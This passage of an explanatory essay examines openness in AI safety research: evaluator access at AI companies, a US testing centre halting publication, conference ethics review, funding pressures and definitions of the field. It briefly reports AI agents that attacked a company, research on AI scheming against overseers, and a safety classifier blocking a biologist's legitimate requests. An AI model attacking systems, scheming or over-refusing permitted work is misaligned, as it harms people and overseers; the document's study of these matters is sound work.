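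Both companies disputed the account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could say whether OpenAI had made major redactions.

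Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

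Six METR employees are in the third tier. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and needs approval to publish.

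The right to object is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing and that METR thinks it should have been included, though they still can't judge who is right. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds some information because it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, because it is a trade secret. If Anthropic labeled each redaction with its reason, outsiders could see how much of the secrecy was for safety.

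Evaluators also leave things out for reasons other than their contracts. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions with the worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

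It is reasonable to worry that evaluators will soften their criticism to keep their access, even if their contract gives them complete freedom to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Only a legal right to inspect would fully remove this worry, because evaluators could then be blunt without losing access.

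The same problem is more severe for employees. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about risk with anyone except the companies. Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'* reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it openly.

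### The US testing centre stops publishing

Governments can test models without relying on a company's goodwill for their income, and CAISI used to publish its findings. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources and carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models internally.

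This was part of a longer retreat from openness. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, the details of agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of how little they reveal about their tests. By November the centre had a new name, no permanent leader and still no published research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

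The government may have a safety reason for its silence, because a detailed assessment of how well a model attacks computers could help criminals choose which model to use and for what. But CAISI could have withheld those details and published the rest. Some officials saw the order to stop as an attempt by the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies to gain more control over model evaluation. A power struggle would explain a complete halt better than concern about particular hazards does.

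OpenAI opposed weakening CAISI and called for it to have more resources. A developer benefits from a competent public tester because a good report from one is more convincing than the developer's own. Britain's AI Security Institute, with six to eight times CAISI's budget, continued to find faults in American models. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. For a time, the US government also blocked American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to models. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

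### Safety researchers as advocates of openness

Defenders of AI safety can fairly point out that in all these disputes the safety researchers wanted more disclosure. They asked for legal protection to test models, the right to publish their findings, and broad access for evaluators. A public letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation has more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. Most of the resistance came from companies protecting trade secrets and from a government concerned with national security.

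This is a good answer to the charge that AI safety research is hostile to openness, but a weaker one to a biologist who can't use Fable 5. The evaluators want information about models and the freedom to report it, while the biologist wants to use the model. METR's desks at Anthropic don't help with her work. However, an evaluator with enough access could measure how many legitimate requests the classifier blocks and publish the figure, which would give her better evidence for her complaint.

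Safety researchers often want more openness about models and tighter control of the models themselves. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton, called for an international registry of serious AI security incidents that would eventually be made public. They also said developers should initially keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks. Under these proposals, other scientists would learn more about what goes wrong inside AI companies, but they might wait longer to use the newest models, which would initially be unavailable over the internet.

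## Impact statements and ethics review: did they change what researchers study?

Concerns about harm may influence which questions researchers study, but this is harder to notice than a classifier blocking a biologist's request. This influence is most likely to occur in ethics review, where a conference or funder asks researchers what harm their work might do and can reject the work.

American universities already had institutional review boards to protect people who take part in studies. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that, under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and that many boards decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects. Some conferences and funders have since set up their own reviews. These are safety measures in the broad sense, but they cover privacy, consent and fairness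 as well as dangerous technology, so a complaint about them is only partly a complaint about AI safety.

### From submission to decision

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has one of the most detailed sets of rules on research ethics and social impact. Its 2026 handbook requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society (NeurIPS, 2026). They don't have to write a separate section on those effects, but they should consider possible harms, and any discussion of these in the main paper counts towards the page limit. In one track, authors who submit a dataset must also attach standard information about its responsible use.

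Scientific reviewers at NeurIPS can flag a paper for a possible breach of the conference's code of ethics. The paper then goes to volunteer ethics reviewers, who are each asked to read up to five papers. They write comments, the authors reply, and the scientific reviewers take both into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

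The code rules out few subjects. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. Otherwise, it mostly asks authors to consider a risk, reduce it or tell readers about it. The code both limits and promotes openness, since authors should put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse but also supply what others need to reproduce and examine their results. NeurIPS encourages reviewers to reward authors for being frank about possible harms.

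Checklists can add to what scientists disclose. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that a major conference on language processing would publish each accepted paper's checklist with the paper. Authors who give misleading answers on the checklist risk rejection.

Funders can ask similar questions before the work begins. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to this European Union research programme listed the ethical issues in their own proposals. At least two outside experts usually screened each proposal in line for funding, and serious problems led to a fuller assessment. Other funders ask about a project's effects on society mainly to hear about the benefits. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader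 Impact Requirements* that this emphasis gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Its guidance ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, but its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. These rules are compatible, because a study can be unacceptable however its authors describe it, but authors had good reason to be confused.

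In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They read every statement of 60 words or fewer to see whether the authors had in effect opted out, and counted 185 cases, about 10 per cent of the papers. Authors opted out in a quarter of the theory papers but only 2 per cent of the papers on applications. The median statement was 138 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

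Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether authors favoured good news, a method they call a crude proxy. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". NeurIPS had asked for both positive and negative outcomes, so some authors may have been repeating the instructions.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, looked more closely at what authors wrote. They took the papers in random order, sorted passages into themes, and stopped after 300 statements, when new ones added little. One researcher did the coding and all three met periodically to check it. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30 per cent of statements, followed by bias (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per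 cent). Only 6 per cent discussed jobs. About a fifth suggested ways to use the work, or AI in general, more safely. Some authors described only benefits, while others ended with a short warning, for example that armies might use any method of this kind.

Writing a statement took little time. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, and found that the majority spent less than two hours on it. At two hours for each of the 1,898 accepted papers, the total would be about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. Teams whose papers were rejected spent time on statements too, but for any one team the work was trivial next to months of research.

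The 2020 requirement was a poor test of whether impact statements change research, because NeurIPS announced it when much of the work was already well advanced and most authors could not have chosen a different topic. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether writing the statements had changed anyone's research agenda. They suggested interviewing researchers and comparing one year's statements with the work done in later years.

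*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS 2021 accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. The conference receives thousands of submissions a year, so one rejection can't have held back the field directly, but it could have made other authors more cautious.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

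Nishi and colleagues tested this more directly at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes all its submissions and reviews public. Of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 (about 5 per cent) had an ethics flag. Flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions, confirmed 446 by hand, and compared each with the original to see what had happened to the part the reviewer objected to.

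| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

Authors left the methods and procedures in question unchanged in 83 per cent of papers. In the other 76, they made changes such as adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or removing details that identified people.

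Nishi and colleagues find the 17 per cent figure concerning, but it does not measure how often authors ignored good advice, because some flags were probably mistaken and some authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. The 25 cases the researchers chose to read in full included six of this kind. It is also hard to tell whether a flag caused the changes that followed, because authors revise rejected papers for many reasons.

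The 25 review histories suggest why flags have so little effect. In most of them, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions when preparing the rejected paper for another conference.

The researchers invited 25 authors to interviews, but only three agreed. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author compared peer review to a coin flip. Another said the team had completely cut an aspect of the work that reviewers kept focusing on, and complained that reviewers have "so much power shaping what stories get seen". It isn't clear that the ethics flag prompted this cut. But if authors respond to flags this way, other scientists see less of the research without it becoming any safer.

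### Stanford's review of grant proposals

Researchers have usually collected their data and run their experiments by the time they submit a paper to a conference. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, before a project is funded. Applicants to one of the university's AI funding programmes describe the main risks their project poses to society and how they will design it to reduce them. The programme picks the proposals it wants to fund, and at least two members of a panel read each one. The panel includes philosophers, sociologists and doctors as well as computer scientists. It can approve a proposal, send it back for a response or, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

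In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, or 39 per cent overall, and eventually supported every proposal. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. The applicants recognised that oppressive employers might use the sensors to watch their staff, but offered no specific protection, so the panel asked for one. The team then promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project, but did not change its research topic.

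Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and heard from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their research. In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a specific change, six expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun, and five said it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher said the panel's advice might have mattered, but it concerned data the team had already collected.

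One of the four changed the project's guiding question. The team had planned to study well-being in buildings. After the panel reacted strongly, the team continued the project but asked instead how to build such a system while protecting privacy, with well-being as one application. This is the clearest case in these studies of a review changing what researchers studied.

Early review probably has more effect than later review, since a plan is easier to change than a finished experiment. But the gap between Stanford's 58 per cent and the 17 per cent at ICLR is weak evidence for this, because the two figures measure different things. At Stanford, researchers reported their own impressions of a process that controlled their funding, while at ICLR outsiders looked for changes in the papers. Some Stanford researchers also said they had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.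 Bernstein and colleagues had designed the process they were evaluating, though they used interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme.

Some of the researchers the panel reviewed worried about its power, but eleven of those interviewed thought it should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. Five of the eleven wanted it to try hard to reach agreement first. Other interviewees, mostly engineers, were more hesitant about letting it reject proposals. One argued that ethical concerns about a line of research can make it more important to investigate. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects.

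Bernstein and colleagues reply that academic freedom is safe because researchers can seek funding elsewhere. That answer is good only while few funders have such a panel, as they partly acknowledge. By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), so it affected only a small part of AI research.

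### Support for review and support for openness

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine-learning researchers and found no statistically significant relationship between how much priority respondents thought AI safety deserved and how openly they thought researchers should share their work. Nor did respondents' knowledge of AI safety have a statistically significant relationship with their views on openness. Respondents who thought safety deserved higher priority were more likely to support reviewing research before publication, as were those who knew more about it.

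The survey recorded opinions, and a researcher who favours openness in general might still hold back a particular result. It also predates ChatGPT, when fewer people had reason to think publishing an AI paper could be dangerous. Still, it suggests that researchers can want a check on harm without wanting more secrecy.

### Projects that nobody started

Some people say that ethics review discourages research, and others say it is an empty formality. Both could be right, because reviewers might leave nearly every submitted paper unchanged while the prospect of review keeps some researchers away from controversial topics.

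Nobody could tell from published papers whether ethics review deters researchers from studying a topic. Suppose 100 research groups consider a sensitive topic and 30 drop it because they expect trouble with reviewers. The other 70 submit papers, and the reviewers ask for no changes. Anyone who examined those 70 papers would conclude that review had no effect, although it had prevented 30 per cent of the work. If review deterred more groups, reviewers would have fewer borderline papers to flag, and review would seem even more harmless.

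Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. In their data, 1,411 of the 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn have no confirmed later version. If flags led authors to abandon all 1,411, then authors changed or dropped about 80 per cent of the projects. If flags had no effect on these papers, the figure is 4 per cent. The true figure is probably much closer to 4 than to 80, because authors also abandon papers when the results are weak, the search will have missed some later versions, and many of the papers flagged in 2026 had little time to reappear.

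The best way to find out whether ethics review changed what AI researchers study would be to ask them which projects they have dropped and why, as interviewers have done in other sciences. The people who answered questions about Stanford's review and ICLR's flags had all gone ahead with their projects. Another way would be to compare the topics of papers at a conference before and after it introduced ethics review, using a similar conference without ethics review as a control.

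Even a confirmed case of a dropped project would not show whether science was worse off. A group that drops one question normally takes up another, so the loss is the difference in value between the two. If the dropped project would have done serious harm, the review worked as intended.

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review research plans before the experiments begin, and to make authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Both changes would make review less of a formality but also more of a deterrent, because an author who received one mistaken flag would have to answer it again at the next conference. Early review would also help show whether ethics review changes what researchers study, because a conference that kept a record of the plans it received could see which ones the authors never carried out and ask them why.

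## How funding, careers and shared assumptions steer safety research

Researchers may also drop an idea because nobody will fund the work or hire them, even if no reviewer has objected to it. Critics say this is common in AI safety research. They argue that a few funders, training programmes and company teams agree on which problems matter, newcomers learn those problems, and people with unconventional ideas run short of money and leave. A stronger claim is that safety's agenda narrows AI research as a whole. That claim needs separate evidence, because a small field could easily narrow itself without affecting neighbouring fields.

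A researcher who fails to get a grant can still pursue the idea and publish it, because nobody has forbidden it. The worry is closer to Polanyi's objection to central direction, except that there is no central planner. Many people's separate and mostly sensible decisions may together direct research in a way that none of them chose.

### How an agenda keeps itself going

Safety research developed largely outside universities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about human extinction as "very fringe". US government funders had little interest in the subject either, so most safety organisations turned to private donors. Many of these donors have strong ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks the causes where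 money does the most good and ranks AI among the greatest dangers.

The best-known of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to groups preparing for very advanced AI. It belongs to the circle that Transformer was criticising, and it is also Transformer's main funder.

Newcomers often enter through fellowships. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Much of its money comes from the same circle of donors. Applicants have good reason to propose something a mentor already works on, and to continue with it if they do well as fellows. Hiring can reinforce this. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for a new team, told Transformer that taking on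 someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

Companies can also influence which problems researchers choose by reviewing papers before publication. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before they were published and commented mostly on how they would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper they can't publish. Studies of conference ethics rules could not detect projects abandoned for this reason. But this is a single anonymous account, and the motive he describes is protecting the company's reputation. He also said staff needed much less evidence to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides, so in his experience the pressure worked against safety research.

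Critics who say safety research follows fashion most often cite mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's internal computation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained that some academics joined in anyway because students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

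This account fits the community that worries about catastrophe better than it fits safety research in general. An automated classification of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences found about 2,300 on safety between 2019 and 2026. Open Philanthropy was acknowledged in 120 of them, and no other philanthropic funder in more than 10. But only about 600 of the papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, including 150 of the 954 published in 2026. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside that community. The count understates the community's output because it excludes reports and blog posts, where its members publish much of their work.

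### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thinks they work on easy problems, and that solving them will not help humanity survive.

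His main explanation is selection. He imagines two graduates with short grants. Alice looks for a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even when its human supervisors see misleading evidence. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and changes subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and gets another grant. Funders can't measure how much either of them has reduced the risk of extinction, but they can see Bob's results.

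A field can quickly move away from a hard problem without anyone deciding that it should, if the people working on it are more likely to give up or lose their funding. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 80 per cent of those on the hard problem leave it, compared with 20 per cent of those on the easy one. After two years, 2 people are still working on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one, so the hard problem's share of researchers has fallen from half to about 6 per cent.

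Wentworth thinks something similar happens when companies choose a theory of risk. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI consults two experts. One believes safety is incompatible with racing, and the other has a view that could be stretched to allow it. The company adopts the more convenient theory, and its safety team works within it.

He also claims that when researchers glimpse the central difficulty and see no way to begin, they turn back to an easier problem within seconds and find a justification later. He blames effective altruism's student clubs for recruiting people without enough technical background. He would prefer people with roughly the ability of someone with a physics PhD, and wants them to form a community mostly separate from the present one.

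Wentworth's argument about selection is his strongest. It requires only that funders reward visible output, which funders in every science do. But it can't show whether the easy problems are the wrong ones, as Wentworth acknowledges. He assumes they are and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. His claim about flinching is much weaker, because he treats any reason a researcher gives for choosing a tractable problem as a possible rationalisation, so the researcher can't prove him wrong.

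A later reviewer on the forum where Wentworth published his argument replied that much of this supposed searching under the streetlight was sensible prioritisation, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another reviewer found his account of selection and recruitment insightful, but thought people could do excellent work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the whole problem. Wentworth's remedy would also create a second closed community, with physicists in place of effective altruists.

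Theoretical approaches like those Wentworth favours also lost support when MIRI's secret programme failed, and outsiders could learn little from that failure. If Alice published a clear account of why she got stuck, the next person could start from there. Funders could encourage this by paying for such accounts. That would weaken the selection Wentworth describes, and nobody would have to agree with him about which problems are important.

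### What counts as AI safety

Other critics object to where the field draws its boundaries. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, which holds that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Most safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many of them follow a narrower one in practice.

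On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is mainly or only about disasters that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find versions of this view in influential papers and in the statements of safety organisations. It marginalises work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. The Engineering Conception limits the field to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how often they will occur. That excludes philosophical arguments about why an intelligent machine might seek power, as well as proposals to license powerful models.

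They judge each definition by whether it explains why existing safety projects belong together and whether it helps reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception explains the grouping poorly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on present-day models and applies equally well to small harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both.

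Their argument about harm includes a claim of gatekeeping. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, but under the Catastrophic Conception, the work counts as safety research only if the team also claims that the results will carry over to much more powerful systems. The people most likely to claim this already believe that catastrophe is the main concern, so a researcher's beliefs would help determine whether the experiment counts.

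One worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, but researchers would have to show that it was. The principle is fair, but they judge their definition under ideal conditions when comparing it with its rivals. A broad field that ranked every project purely by how much harm it prevents would do better than one that excludes some projects in advance, but real funders can't rank projects so well. In a broad field they might favour harms that are easy to measure, and for many years hardly anyone outside the narrow community studied catastrophic risk.

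In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued in *Science* that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the most important questions about AI safety. They said researchers also had to study the people and institutions around a system. They were concerned partly because governments were starting to spend heavily on safety and were looking to the technical safety community for advice. A fairness researcher whose work isn't counted as safety research can still publish, but may lose a grant or a seat on an advisory panel.

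Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed work, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found research on a wide range of risks, from the design of AI systems to their use. They concluded that this breadth contradicts the common association of AI safety with extinction, though they did not dismiss concern about it.

Both descriptions can be true of different groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly left out the forums and technical reports where people concerned with catastrophe often publish, and they recommend that later reviews include them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini relied heavily on definitions of the field from prominent researchers and organisations, and these may be narrower than the work most people in the field do. If so, the narrow definition affects who speaks for AI safety more than it affects what researchers study.

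### Safety and ethics as separate communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45 per cent of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both.

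They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. They could connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

The separation is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors according to their papers, so writing a paper together in itself makes two people more likely to get the same label. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between an author's label and their papers. Of the same 4,564 authors, 51 per cent had a mixed record, so the two communities are unlikely to be completely separate.

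Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, not because of the divide between the communities.

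The conferences published similar numbers of papers purely about ethics (2,959) and purely about safety (2,874), so the separation between the two communities doesn't show that one is crowding out the other. The more likely harm is duplicated effort, for instance when safety researchers study how to interpret a model and ethics researchers study how to explain its decisions without reading one another's work.

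### What company researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for papers from several institutions according to the number of authors from each.

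By this measure, work on safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once people are using a system. They conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, since only 4 per cent of company papers covered any of them. The share of university papers was also low, at 6 per cent. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the topics are easier to compare using rates, which are calculated here from the published counts.

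| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Companies clearly published less about misinformation and medicine. They published about twice as much, proportionally, on accuracy, which customers care about. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and disclosure, but the numbers are tiny, and the companies' rate for persuasion is based on only six papers. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words.

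Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. Their data can't separate the two. The interest in accuracy suggests commercial motives, as does the lack of published research on misinformation, since research on how a product misleads people could be used in a lawsuit. The emphasis on alignment could come from either, because training a model to follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. Some topics may be missing only from the published record, since a company can study how persuasive its chatbot is without publishing the results.

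Company research also attracts much more attention. Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities in the sample combined. Companies therefore have a lot of influence over any student who chooses a topic by looking at which papers other people cite.

### Could safety narrow AI research as a whole?

Safety research is a small part of AI research, even on a broad definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts work on bias, explainability and robustness as well as alignment, but excludes most policy research. It identifies English-language safety articles with a classifier trained on examples its staff labelled. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. The annual number grew by 312 per cent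 over that period, but the rest of AI research grew too. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had earlier found a similarly small share.

Newer figures are slightly higher. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Its totals for all AI articles are 261,681 and 459,932, so safety made up about 4.5 per cent of American AI articles and 1.5 per cent of Chinese ones. The rounded world shares on the same pages imply about 3 per cent globally. All of these are estimates because, as ETO notes, the field has no agreed definition.

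Even if all those articles had replaced articles on other AI topics, the rest of AI research would have lost only about 3 per cent of its output. The real loss must be smaller, since some people came into the field because they were worried about AI. Safety articles do get more attention, averaging 28 citations each compared with 16 for AI articles in general. With a 2 per cent share of articles, they would therefore receive about 3.5 per cent of citations, which is still small.

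Industry has much more influence over the field. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which uses a broader list of notable models, attributed nearly 90 per cent of those released in 2024 to industry. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. On that estimate, Coefficient Giving's grants for advanced AI since January 2024 would pay to train about one such model.

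Industry also appears to influence which topics AI researchers study. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the variety of subjects in AI papers had stopped growing in recent years, and that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, which requires large amounts of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, health and the ethics of AI.

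Safety research can't have caused much of this narrowing, which would almost certainly have happened without it. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, dated the rapid growth of safety research only to 2015, and in 2020 fewer than 1 per cent of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences were about safety. Deep learning attracted researchers because it worked and because companies could afford it.

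But the argument from size is getting weaker. Safety's share of accepted papers at those three conferences reached about 8 per cent in 2026, on a narrower definition than ETO's. A field of that size can affect what students choose to learn, particularly if it offers fellowships and the rest of the department does not.

A small group can also have a large effect outside its own field if companies adopt its views. The team that sets a model's safeguards may be tiny, but its decisions affect every biologist who uses the model. Those decisions restrict a tool, though, and researchers are still free to choose their questions. The evidence that the range of ideas has narrowed applies mainly to the community that studies catastrophic risk, and is weak for AI research as a whole.

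### Publishing outside journals

Many safety researchers skip journals and conferences. They post papers on public servers before review, or write for LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of an internet community devoted to clear reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years" at the leading edge of AI. A warning about a model may be out of date by the time reviewers approve it.

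This is free exchange in the ordinary sense, and in some ways a better form of it. Anyone can read the work without paying, and detailed criticism can arrive within hours. Authors can post a failed experiment or a half-finished argument that no journal would accept. Peer review in computer science also has problems. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have had chatbots write their reviews that one major conference publicly condemned the practice.

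Making research open to everyone doesn't guarantee that the right people will read it, though. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding academic venues: they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, they were too busy, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The last reason is the most worrying, because outside specialists are the most likely to notice an error that everyone in the group shares. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires members to earn the trust of existing ones, and a professional job in the field is not enough. Under Merton's norm of universalism, a newcomer's argument should count for as much as a member's.

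In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it, with experiments fifty years earlier that claimed to teach apes language. Researchers in those experiments wanted to believe in their apes and read too much into the animals' behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues feared that a close-knit group already expecting dangerous AI could make the same mistake. They took the risk of scheming seriously and asked for better evidence. They could easily find the studies they criticised because the researchers had made them public. Researchers can publish quickly and still have their work scrutinised if they post it first and then actively invite outsiders to review it.

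### Kuhn's defence of shared problems

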